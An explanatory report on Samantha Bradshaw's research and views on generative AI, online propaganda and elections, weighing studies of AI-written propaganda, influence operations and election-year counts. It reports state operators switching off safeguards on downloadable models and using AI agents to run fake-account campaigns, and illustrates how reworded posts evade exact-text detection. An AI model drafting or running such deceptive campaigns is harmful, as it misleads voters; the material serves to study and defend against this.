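# Samantha Bradshaw on generative AI, disinformation and elections

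## Bradshaw's research and how online propaganda worked before generative AI

Samantha Bradshaw is an assistant professor at American University in Washington, D.C., who studies how governments, political parties and the firms they hire use social media to manipulate public opinion. She was publishing on the subject by 2017, years before ChatGPT and similar tools brought generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request) to a mass audience. Since 2023 she has also commented on how this software affects disinformation and elections. She thinks it makes disinformation cheaper to produce and harder to detect, but that much of the alarm about it is overdone. In both judgements she is comparing it with the older online propaganda she spent years cataloguing, which people made by hand and with simple code.

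Bradshaw's first job in the field was at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, where she worked on cybersecurity and internet policy, as she recalled in APSIA's *Five Questions for Samantha Bradshaw*. She finished a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2020, held postdoctoral posts at Stanford University until July 2022, then moved to American University. In October 2024 she became one of three co-directors of the university's research centre on security and new technology, according to American University's *Center for Security, Innovation, and New Technology Welcomes New Co-Directors* (2024). The centre's staff page, *Meet Our Team*, lists her as director.

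### The Oxford country surveys

At Oxford, Bradshaw worked in the Computational Propaganda Project. Computational propaganda is the use of automation, algorithms and personal data to spread political messages online. The project's best-known product was an inventory of countries in which at least one government agency or political party was using social media to manipulate opinion. Bradshaw and the Oxford professor Philip Howard wrote the first three editions. The inventory listed 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019, according to *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019). The last published count was 81, in the 2020 edition, which came out in January 2021.

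To arrive at the figure in *Industrialized Disinformation*, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) searched news databases and search engines for terms such as "bot", "troll" and "sock puppet". They scored each article for the credibility of its outlet and threw out content farms and hyper-partisan blogs. Research assistants then looked for further evidence in government, academic and think-tank reports, and wrote up the results as country case studies. Experts checked the drafts and suggested sources in local languages.

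The team acknowledged that this method misses covert activity that journalists and investigators haven't exposed, and that for many countries, including Brazil, China and India, they relied on English-language reporting. The rise from 28 to 81 countries therefore reflects both real growth and increased press attention, and the inventory can't separate the two. It is better evidence of how widespread the practice was, and of what the people behind it did, than of how much it grew.

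| What the 2020 inventory found | Countries, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Accounts run by people | 79 |
| Disinformation or manipulated media | 76 |
| Government agencies taking part | 62 |
| Parties or candidates taking part | 61 |
| Trolling of opponents, activists or journalists | 59 |
| Automated accounts | 57 |
| Private firms working for political clients | 48 |
| Advertising targeted with personal data | 30 |
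| Hacked, stolen or impersonated accounts | 14 |

Private firms were the newest participants in online propaganda. Bradshaw and colleagues had found them at work in only nine countries in 2017. They also traced almost $60 million in contracts with these firms since 2009, and thought the true total was much higher.

### Disinformation and what is new about it

Bradshaw separates disinformation from misinformation by intent. In American University's *Disinformation, Part 2*, a podcast interview from September 2023, she defined disinformation as content designed to deceive. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people pass on without knowing that it is false. The same post can start as disinformation and become misinformation, as when someone invents a story about closed polling stations and a neighbour who believes it shares it.

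Some of Bradshaw's own research does not fit this definition easily. The podcast's host brought up one case, from the aftermath of the 2017 Women's March in the United States, in which Russian operators posed online as Black women and disparaged white feminists. Fact-checkers have little to correct in such posts, because the resentment and the inequalities it draws on are real even though the speaker is fake. This is why Bradshaw replied that "you can't just fact check racism". The Shorenstein Center's *Disinformation Without Deception*, on a later talk of hers, summarises her research on Russian messaging in Côte d'Ivoire and Mali. She argues there that misleading content can influence even people who recognise it as misleading, because it fits grievances they already hold. If she is right, detecting falsehoods solves only part of the problem, whether or not AI is involved.

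She does not regard propaganda itself as new. In the 2023 interview she named four features that set today's disinformation apart.

Social media algorithms determine who sees online propaganda. Companies want to hold users' attention for as long as possible, and their algorithms favour rumour, fear, anger and other emotional material because it does that well. A government ministry can still push a message down to the public, but ordinary users now also make and share propaganda among themselves, often without being paid. Bots are automated accounts that imitate human users, and a few hundred of them liking and sharing a post can make a person or an idea look far more popular than it is.

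The last feature is data, which campaigners can use to aim a message at people with particular beliefs, values or interests and to measure how many of them looked at it and for how long. They use these measurements to decide which messages to keep and which to rewrite.

Bradshaw's example of targeting was the 2016 US presidential election, in which one effort worked to energise Donald Trump's core voters while another tried to discourage Black voters who might have supported Hillary Clinton. She treated the two as parts of a broad strategy but did not say who ran it. The example shows how data lets a campaigner send opposite messages to different groups, and neither group need see the other's messages. It illustrates what the efforts were meant to do, but she did not estimate how many people stayed at home because of them.

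Targeting is also the least new of these features. Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University who sat on a panel with Bradshaw in April 2023, said that political micro-targeting dates to the 1970s at the latest, and that vendors had been promising since the 1960s that computers would upend politics. The panel's transcript is PolCommTech's *The Uses of AI in Canadian Politics* (2023). But targeting, as Bradshaw describes it, also includes testing the message, measuring the response and refining the message.

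### A campaign before generative AI

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shape what a target audience thinks, discusses or does. Before generative AI, running one online took a lot of tedious work.

Before generative AI, an online propaganda campaign began with people registering accounts, keeping them active and making them look like members of the community they were meant to influence. Bradshaw and colleagues cite leaked documents from 2018 that describe a Venezuelan military structure in which each person could manage 23 accounts, so a brigade of 500 could run 11,500. Recruits signed up for Twitter and Instagram at government-approved kiosks and received coupons for food and goods in return.

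Operators commonly used stolen photographs of real people for their fake accounts, so anyone who found the original picture could tell that the account was fake. By 2019 some operators had moved to portraits made by generative adversarial networks, an early form of generative AI in which one program produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The 2020 inventory found that influence operations used deepfake technology more often for these portraits than for political deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. It found few political deepfakes, as ordinary editing was enough to mislead people. Before Argentina's 2019 election, for example, somebody doctored a video of the security minister, Patricia Bullrich, to make her appear drunk.

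Operators typically wrote a message once and pasted it across many accounts, a practice that researchers call copypasta. They could paste it by hand or use bots, which also shared and retweeted it to reach as many people as possible. In Honduras, several public institutions, including the national television station, set up bots to undermine public debate. Investigators traced all of the accounts to a single range of internet addresses.

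Bradshaw was unimpressed by most of this. Seen up close, she told the April 2023 panel, most campaigns "are not very sophisticated", and the copying and automated sharing are easy to detect. In the podcast that September she explained why copypasta was such a gift to investigators: dozens of supposedly unconnected people were posting identical sentences with identical spelling mistakes. (Generative AI weakens this clue, because it can reword the message for every account.)

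When the 2020 inventory came out, Bradshaw described much of the activity as professionalised, with firms selling disinformation for hire, in comments on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Samantha Bradshaw* page. That is consistent with her description of copied-and-pasted messages, since a firm with contracts, staff and an advertising budget can still paste the same sentence 500 times.

A harder problem is that researchers mostly know about the campaigns that were caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. The claim that most campaigns are unsophisticated is well supported for the exposed cases but only a reasonable guess for the rest. The inventory also gives some reason for caution, because accounts run by people turned up in more countries than bots did. Bradshaw and her colleagues thought such accounts were becoming more common. The people running them could comment, argue and send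 private messages, which is harder to spot than mass retweeting.

### Actors, behaviour and content

Platforms can look for influence operations by examining who runs the accounts, how the accounts act, and what they post. Bradshaw used this scheme of actors, behaviour and content in the 2023 podcast to explain how companies detect campaigns. It comes from *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), a working paper by Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika. The scheme has influenced many of the largest technology companies, according to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*.

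Looking for actors is similar to ordinary counter-intelligence and uses cybersecurity skills. The investigator tries to show that a supposed hacker or local activist is really someone else, such as a Russian military officer. Behaviour covers bots, troll farms, paid engagement and anything else that makes a few people look like many. Content is the post itself, such as a false cancer cure or a doctored photograph. François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, governments had focused on content, and the companies had focused on behaviour.

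A 2014 hoax shows that false content, the coordination behind it and the actor responsible can be exposed at different times. On 11 September, a set of apparently unrelated Twitter accounts began reporting a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The organisers also used videos and a dedicated website, and sent alarming messages to officials and the media. The story failed quickly because officials could establish that there had been no accident. The coordination among the accounts became clear later. The platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg, was responsible.

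A company that does not want to rule on political truth can judge accounts by their behaviour instead. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves. The company said it had acted "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". Facebook did not need to cite the content to justify the removal, though later analysis found that it included hate speech and photographs altered to show politicians in wheelchairs, which were meant to raise doubts about their health.

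The drawback is that outsiders can rarely check such decisions. A platform can see far more of how accounts operate than a university researcher can, an imbalance François called immense. But anyone can read a post, which helps explain why copypasta mattered so much to researchers like Bradshaw. It was a sign of coordinated behaviour that they could find in the content, without access to a company's records.

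Between January 2019 and November 2020, Facebook and Twitter announced the removal of more than 317,000 accounts and pages that they linked to state-backed manipulation, according to a tally by Bradshaw and colleagues. About 294,000 of these were Twitter accounts. Nobody knows what share of all such accounts and pages the platforms removed.

### Bradshaw's statements on generative AI

Bradshaw has said fairly little about generative AI in public, and most of it aloud. No testimony, long article or full-length interview by her on the subject has come to light from 2024 to 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, lists her as one of several contributors to a paper on measuring the technology's effects, so its conclusions cannot simply count as hers. Her own recent work has mostly dealt with other matters, including laws against "fake news", the deceptive use of internet infrastructure,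 and safety in online games. The known statements are these:

- **April 2023** (posted on the 12th): a panel on AI in Canadian politics, recorded live for the podcast *Wonks and War Rooms*; spoken remarks.
- **September 2023**: American University's podcast *Big World*; spoken interview.
- **19 November 2024**: a panel on election interference at a Singapore conference, in the programme published by RSIS (2024); conference talk.
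- **19 November 2024**: the social network Bluesky, where Bradshaw gave her main takeaway from the conference; short written post.

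## What Bradshaw says generative AI changes in influence operations

ChatGPT had been public for less than five months when Bradshaw spoke on the April 2023 panel, so she was mostly forecasting. The changes she described there and in a podcast that September were in how propagandists write their material and disguise their accounts. She was much less sure that these changes would help them reach more people.

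### Cheaper content and more people making it

Bradshaw starts with the labour that generative AI saves. In the September podcast from American University, she said that content farms, which churn out large numbers of low-quality articles, could now produce misleading text and images in minutes, work that used to take days and many staff. On the April panel, she also concluded that lower costs would let more entrants into the business. A group that could not afford a staff of writers might manage with one person and an AI subscription.

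A campaign can produce more propaganda without reaching more people. In September Bradshaw called the spread of AI content "a different question", and said the answer would depend on how well platforms detected harmful actors. In April she had said, more loosely, that AI reduces the cost of "generating and disseminating" propaganda. AI can generate a fake article in seconds, but the article still needs an account to post it, an algorithm to recommend it and, to spread widely, real people to share it.

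### Many wordings, chosen audiences and invented faces

Bradshaw singled out ChatGPT's ability to reword text, according to PolCommTech's transcript of the panel. A language model can phrase one message in many ways while keeping its core meaning, so a propagandist no longer has to paste the same text everywhere.

Generative AI can also tailor the message. In the podcast, Bradshaw described asking a model for something that a particular audience would find compelling and getting back several versions. Campaigners were already sending different messages to different groups in 2016, but somebody had to write each one. A model can do that writing, but it does not supply the data about who believes what or a way to get each version to the right readers.

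An operator can generate a profile picture of someone who looks as if they belong in the community the operator wants to enter. Bradshaw thought this would make fakes harder for ordinary users to spot. In her view, specialists have a better chance of detecting generated pictures than generated text. A generated portrait may contain technical traces of the software that made it, which gives specialists more to examine than a paragraph does.

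Bradshaw expected copypasta and telltale spelling mistakes to disappear from influence operations because language models write good English.

### An invented example with 200 accounts

Suppose someone controls 200 fake accounts and wants a town to believe that a polling station turned voters away. All 200 accounts post the same sentence, "Mill Street closed early and sent voters home." An investigator who searches for that sentence finds every account, and can be fairly sure that 200 strangers did not write it independently.

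Now the operator has a language model write 200 versions of the message. One account posts "They locked the doors on Mill Street with people still in line", and another posts "My aunt got turned away at Mill Street tonight". A search for either sentence finds only one account and nothing that connects it to the other 199.

The investigator could still find the 200 accounts with software that groups posts by meaning. But suppose 300 real residents have also posted about the rumour, some because they believe it and some to ask whether it is true. The search then returns 500 accounts, and the posts alone do not show which are fake.

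The platform's records may help identify the fake accounts. Suppose the operator opened 170 of them in a single week, when only three of the 300 residents joined.

| Check | One identical sentence | 200 different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact text | All 200 fakes | One fake per search |
| Search by meaning | 200 fakes, 300 residents | 200 fakes, 300 residents |
| Search by meaning, then keep accounts opened that week | 170 fakes, 3 residents | 170 fakes, 3 residents |

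The last check misses 30 fakes and catches three innocent people, so a company would want to look at several kinds of behaviour before removing anyone. But rewording the posts doesn't change the result. Bradshaw similarly argued in the podcast that platforms may struggle to recognise an AI-written campaign from its content alone, but might stop it before the posts reach anybody's feed if they watch how accounts behave.

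Outside researchers cannot run that last check, so they lose more from the disappearance of copypasta than the companies do.

### Does AI text persuade people?

On the April panel, Bradshaw discussed persuasion as well as cost. Citing experiments by a former colleague, Josh Goldstein, she said that AI-generated messages were mostly as persuasive as real propaganda and sometimes more so. She added that more credible messages could have "a much greater impact" than bots pushing posts out in bulk. The experiments support her claim about persuasion fairly well, but they don't really support her claim about impact.

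Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) is the published version, titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They ran their survey in December 2021 using text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now outdated. They started from six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as a guide to style, then had it write three new articles.

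The 8,221 American respondents each read articles on two topics and rated their agreement with the main claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Respondents also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading about them, which gave the researchers a baseline.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
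| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited instructions, best of three | 52.7% |

On its own, GPT-3 did slightly worse than the human propagandists. The gap was no longer statistically significant once a person discarded two bad articles out of the 18 or wrote better instructions. Bradshaw's summary therefore slightly overstated how well GPT-3 did alone, though it was about right for GPT-3 with a human editor.

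The 52.7% figure, the only one in which AI beats the original, needs more caution. The researchers chose the "best" article on each topic based on which had persuaded the most respondents. A propagandist would have to run a similar test to identify that article, and choosing the highest of three scores tends to overstate how persuasive the article is.

A related experiment by Spitale and colleagues also found a small advantage for AI. They showed true and false tweets to 697 people in five countries. Respondents scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 at recognising those by GPT-3, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

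Goldstein's respondents read the articles they were given in a survey, whereas people on social media can scroll past propaganda. The human-written propaganda was also a weak benchmark, since only 38.7% of respondents found it trustworthy. Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well as GPT-3, and there is good reason to think they do. But an AI article that persuades about as well as a human one saves the propagandist work without increasing the impact per reader.

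### A Russia-linked site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies a real operation that switched to AI partway through. Its website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news site and published under invented journalists' names. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation.

Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly's operators copied articles word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and sometimes swapped in DC Weekly's name. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article from the first day of the change carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

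The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site adopted AI, its daily output was 2.4 times what it had been in the busier part of the earlier period. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

They also reported that the site covered a wider range of topics. They measured this by entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and higher when it mixes several, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site as a whole covered more. The change in sources is more direct evidence. After the switch, the operators drew on Fox News and on Russian state media, including material that the AI translated into English.

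To test persuasion, the team showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, taken from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents found the site equally credible in both periods. Wack and colleagues couldn't rule out other changes inside the operation, and they had no figures for what it spent. Still, the site published far more after the switch and its articles remained about as persuasive, which is close to what Bradshaw predicted about scale.

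Some articles still contained notes the model had added about its instructions. One described a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and another a slant in favour of Republicans and Donald Trump. Bradshaw described this kind of tailoring in the same month the site made its switch. Other notes show that the model also scored news stories for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to rewrite, so its role went beyond the writing Bradshaw had talked about.

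Persuasion may not be the best measure of such a site, because the rewritten news only had to make DC Weekly look like a newspaper. Most of it served as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One of them claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

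Two members of the team, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, have since tried to measure attention instead. They and other Clemson researchers tracked fabricated stories about Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview about that work, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, by observing that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. A survey that asks people whether they agree with an article would not detect that kind of success.

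### Old tactics at greater scale, or new ones

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence operations for Graphika and found that AI had made them faster and larger but not better. Much of the output was poor, with broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and watermarks still visible on AI-made profile pictures. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that earlier expectations of sophisticated, convincing campaigns had been largely overstated.

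The case of Shadow Play, a pro-China network, supports Bradshaw's distinction between producing content and spreading it. By 2023 the network had published more than 4,500 videos, with AI voices reading the scripts. Its channels received 120 million views, but some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

*Cheap Tricks* provides less support for Bradshaw's forecast that clues would disappear as AI produced fluent English and endless variation. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found grammatical errors, nearly identical headlines, and AI instructions that operators had pasted into articles by mistake across the fake news sites of CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 sites in 2025. A model can write 200 different sentences, but the operator has to ask for them and check the output, which many operators evidently don't do.

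There is also little evidence of more entrants. Several of the nine operations have links to states that were already running influence operations, and researchers have tracked one of the nine, the pro-China operation Spamouflage, since 2019. Sneer Review is the best hint of a different kind of entrant. Accounts using its methods posted for and against China, and in support of Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's governing party. Graphika suspects a commercial firm with several clients, but such firms were common before generative AI.

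Graphika could review only operations that somebody had caught, and Bradshaw's older research had the same problem. Graphika's low estimate of reach is also open to dispute, because the French agency that monitors foreign interference judged that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, even though its posts drew little engagement. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports nearly the opposite trend on quality. Its analysis of pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 found them behaving more like humans, and using AI for pictures and translation instead of flooding the site. That result comes from the company's own research and depends on its software having picked out the right accounts.

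Renée DiResta, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, sees a deeper change. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that influence operations are being transformed by generative AI and AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions, such as running an account, with little human direction. She thinks AI can raise the quality of campaigns as well as their quantity, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

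Bradshaw's opening example is Iranian state propagandists' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) likewise reports that US adversaries have used AI to plan large campaigns. US Senator Mark Warner told Drozdiak that the tools can help foreign actors work out which audiences to target.

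Graphika and DiResta disagree less than they seem to. Graphika judged operations mainly by what they published, and a badly written post reveals little about the planning behind it. Both accounts describe familiar tactics, such as fake people and fake newspapers. But by 2026 AI could do more of the work these tactics require, including some of the work Bradshaw had expected to slow propagandists down.

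### AI agents and the work of running fake accounts

In September 2023 Bradshaw was not fully convinced that AI would be "apocalyptic for democracy", partly because bad actors still had to register accounts, act like normal users, spend time on social media and embed themselves in communities. She called this "no easy task".

Registering accounts has since become easier to automate. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and quickly fill them with false posts. The agents ran on Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. Much of the report relies on US officials who spoke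 anonymously. If the report is accurate, operators no longer need recruits like the Venezuelans who signed up for accounts at government kiosks.

Imitating a normal user may also be getting easier. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes research in which a person sets the goal and AI agents, on their own, write posts, learn what works, copy what succeeds for other agents and echo one another. The conversation looks genuine because every post is different and the coordination is hard to see.

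That weakens the behavioural checks in the 200-account example but doesn't remove them. Agents that copy and echo one another still create a pattern, and a platform can compare thousands of accounts at once, which a user reading a single thread cannot do. Bradshaw's reassurance therefore holds only in part. A fake account still has to act, and the platform can record what it does. But the labour of running accounts, which used to limit how many a small group could manage, protects people much less than it did in 2023.

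Joining a community is harder to automate, because real members have to answer the newcomer, trust it and repeat what it posts. Frenkel and colleagues described the campaigns they reported on as crude. Three weeks later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous "AI swarms" running influence operations at scale. They use "swarm" to mean a coordinated group of agents that persists over time and adapts. A few hundred crude agents can open many accounts without being a swarm in this sense.

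## Whether AI mattered in the 2024 elections and since

In September 2023, the host of American University's podcast asked Bradshaw how AI would change disinformation before the 2024 US presidential election. She was "not fully convinced" that it would be "apocalyptic for democracy", but she expected many new problems in detecting disinformation and limiting its spread. AI did not destroy democracy in 2024, but it could do an election a good deal of harm without going that far. Her comments after the vote were more specific.

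### Bradshaw's view after the US vote

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after the US election, Bradshaw spoke about misinformation and AI at a conference in Singapore. Tan, Prada and colleagues (2025) summarised the talk for the organisers in *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024*, so the wording is not Bradshaw's.

By their account, Bradshaw named four dangers: more persuasive misinformation, a flood of it, personalised political messages, and tricks that keep people from voting. She said AI had improved the grammar and fluency of disinformation, notably for Spanish-speaking voters, but studies still found human-made disinformation more effective. She also mentioned the argument that people could make high-quality fakes long before generative AI. AI also lets campaigns produce large volumes of misinformation without the copying and pasting that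 used to expose them, she said. Most misinformation has a small audience, often of strong partisans and conspiracy theorists, but she thought the effects on those groups could still be profound. She also thought the volume made work harder for journalists and fact-checkers.

The summary has no similar reassurance about personalised messages or voter suppression. Bradshaw's example of suppression was a deepfake that spreads false information about candidates or voting procedures. A small audience is less reassuring in that case, because a lie about a polling place can work even if it fools only some people in one town for a day.

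The same day, Bradshaw wrote on Bluesky that her main takeaway from the event was that "AI threats are overhyped", and that people should focus instead on polarisation and trust in the media. Her takeaway partly reflected what others had said there. The keynote speaker, Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, had described AI in that year's elections as "pervasive, but not persuasive". Bradshaw wrote the post before the panel on generative AI, which the host, RSIS, held on the conference's second day. A panelist, Doowan Lee of the company EdgeTheory, thought it too early to say whether AI's impact was overhyped or underhyped, and described a deepfake that drew millions of views just before Bangladesh's election in January 2024.

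Still, the post probably reflects her own opinion, as of November 2024, of where attention should go. It fits the doubts she expressed in her talk, and in the 2023 podcast she had already said that racist and sexist disinformation called for building trust and reducing polarisation. She offered no evidence in the post, and she is not known to have confirmed or revised this view since.

Bradshaw seems to have changed her mind about how persuasive AI is. In April 2023 she rated AI messages about as persuasive as real propaganda and warned about their impact. By November 2024, if the summary is accurate, she thought humans were still better at persuasion. Her views on cost, tailoring and detection had hardly changed. So she expected AI to have less effect on voters than she had in 2023, but she still thought it made propagandists' work easier.

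### Few viral fakes, many more attempts

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, make the fullest case that people overestimated AI's effect on elections. They gathered counts from countries that voted in 2023 and 2024, including these:

| Where | What researchers or companies examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
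| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 in that year's EU and French elections combined.

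All these figures depend on someone recognising AI, and the most convincing fakes are the hardest to recognise. But AI content would be common only if the undercount were very large. If the Indian researchers had missed four out of every five AI-made messages, the true share would still have been about 6%.

Simon and Altay also explain why large amounts of AI content might have little effect. People have to see a false story before it can affect them, and voters' attention is limited. Those who consume the most misinformation tend to go looking for it, and they had plenty before AI. Most people who do see a message don't change their vote. In one analysis of 40 field experiments, the estimated average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average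 of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Since well-funded campaigns struggle to persuade people, troll farms using chatbots probably will too.

In *Cyber Threats to Canada’s Democratic Process* (2025), Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's signals intelligence agency, recorded 102 attempts to target elections with generative AI in 2023 and 2024. It had recorded only one between 2021 and 2023. The 102 attempts affected 41 elections, or 27% of those held.

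The agency reached its total of 151 elections by adding 124 national votes to the 2024 European Parliament election, which it counted 27 times, once for each member state. It looked for any use of generative AI to create or spread disinformation in the 12 months before each vote. The 102 cases consist of 60 disinformation campaigns, 36 known or likely networks of bots, and six cases of harassment with sexual deepfakes. (The agency's own summary gives 34 bot networks, but only 36 makes the total add up.)

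This rule counts a large campaign and a feeble one equally. It also includes some old techniques, since the agency often identified bot networks by their AI-generated profile pictures, which operators were already using in 2019. The two periods overlap in 2023, so the rise from one to 102 does not compare separate periods.

The agency's conclusions are closer to Simon and Altay's than they might appear from its numbers. It judged that most foreign AI content probably gains little visibility in democracies. Doppelganger, a Russian network, drew only 800,000 views across its 700 fake websites between November 2023 and August 2024. The agency considered it "very unlikely", a chance of roughly 10 to 30%, that disinformation or AI-enabled activity would fundamentally undermine Canada's next general election. That is a high probability for such a serious outcome.

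So the number of attempts can grow while their effect on votes stays close to zero. The disagreement is about the future. The agency expects foreign operators to reach more people as they improve their methods, whereas Simon and Altay expect the ordinary limits on persuasion to hold.

The six harassment cases shouldn't be judged by their effect on votes either. Most of the targets were women, and the harm is that a candidate may withdraw from public life. Simon and Altay also recognise this harm, and argue that focusing too much on swayed voters distracts from it.

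### AI that nobody hides

Most of these counts concern false or deceptive content, but much of the AI-generated political content in 2024 was neither. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for a working paper called *Generative Propaganda*. (The DC Weekly study has the same main title but different authors.) In both places they interviewed people who combat propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India they also interviewed influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content.

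Many of the fact-checkers and officials had expected a wave of deepfakes and saw relatively few. Daepp and her co-authors sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether they flattered or attacked the candidate, and by whether the use of AI was obvious:

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fake": a candidate's cloned voice sings | "Auth fake": a candidate approves an AI dub of a speech into another language |
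| **Hostile** | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces appear in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": somebody alters a speech to add a controversial remark |

Indian creators had practical reasons to be open about using AI. They feared defamation cases, and they could lose clients if they became known for deceiving people. Openness didn't seem to weaken the message. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made one candidate's image cartoonish because people who understood its message "do not care whether the image is real".

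Anonymous trolls and foreign governments have much less to fear from Indian courts or clients, so Daepp and her co-authors worry less about realistic fakes than about efficiency, because AI lets a small team vary its wording, work in several languages and turn text into video. One Indian influencer said that varied captions from ChatGPT helped get a hashtag trending without fact-checkers noticing that it was paid for. Bradshaw had described this loss of copypasta (identical, copied text) in 2023. In Taiwan, a burst of reworded posts followed a government alert whose English version mistook a satellite for a missile.

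Interviews are good evidence of why people use AI, but not of how often they use it or how well it works. But they also reveal a gap in Simon and Altay's figures. A thousand paid captions praising a candidate may contain no false claim, so a fact-checker would have no reason to log them.

Bradshaw's research in Côte d'Ivoire and Mali, on whether Russian narratives change how people see foreign powers, also concerns influence without deception. The abstract of her talk at the Shorenstein Center does not mention AI, so any link to AI is an inference. If her finding about existing grievances also applies to AI-generated content, realistic fakes add little, because the audience doesn't have to be fooled. Cheap translation and messages written around local grievances could add more. That would support Bradshaw's doubts about the alarm over deepfakes, but it would also mean that researchers looking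 only for deepfakes would miss part of AI's role.

### Measuring effects on votes, trust and conversation

Bradshaw contributed to the Carnegie Endowment paper *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms that generative AI might do to public information. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine relied on one-off surveys or laboratory experiments.

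Lai and her co-authors concluded that a serious study has to establish how it will detect AI-made content, what the situation was beforehand, whether the setting is fairly self-contained (like a hospital or a court) or sprawling (like a democracy), and what else could have caused the change. Elections are hard to study on nearly all of these counts. They suggested that a narrower study might work, one that asks people who had planned to vote what information they used and whether it led them to the right polling place.

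By these standards, nobody has measured how much AI mattered in 2024. Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in polls or turnout. That is a fair argument against very large effects, but ordinary polling error would hide a shift of half a percentage point in a close race, and they accept that the evidence does not exclude subtle influence. Bradshaw's word "overhyped" is therefore well justified as a comparison with the predictions, some of which were wild, but it is not a finding about the size of the effect.

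AI's effect on trust is even harder to assess. In her post, Bradshaw treated trust in the media, rather than AI, as the thing to worry about, but AI may itself be damaging trust. Brookie thought so, even though he knew of no election that AI had definitively swung. According to the conference summary, Bradshaw too had said that AI was making polarisation and distrust worse.

The evidence on this is thin. In a small German experiment, people who watched a deepfake then found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. Simon and Altay point out that the participants saw one short clip and that the researchers didn't follow up with them later. They think people may respond to fakes by relying more on sources they already trust. Settling the question would require years of survey data.

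Conversation is easier to measure than votes or trust. In their interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill and Warren explained how their Clemson team measured conversation about stories from Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the false stories about President Zelenskyy. The team followed 11 stories about his supposed extravagance, many of which contained a word that people had not previously connected with him. One story claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery, so the team could count the posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and Cartier.

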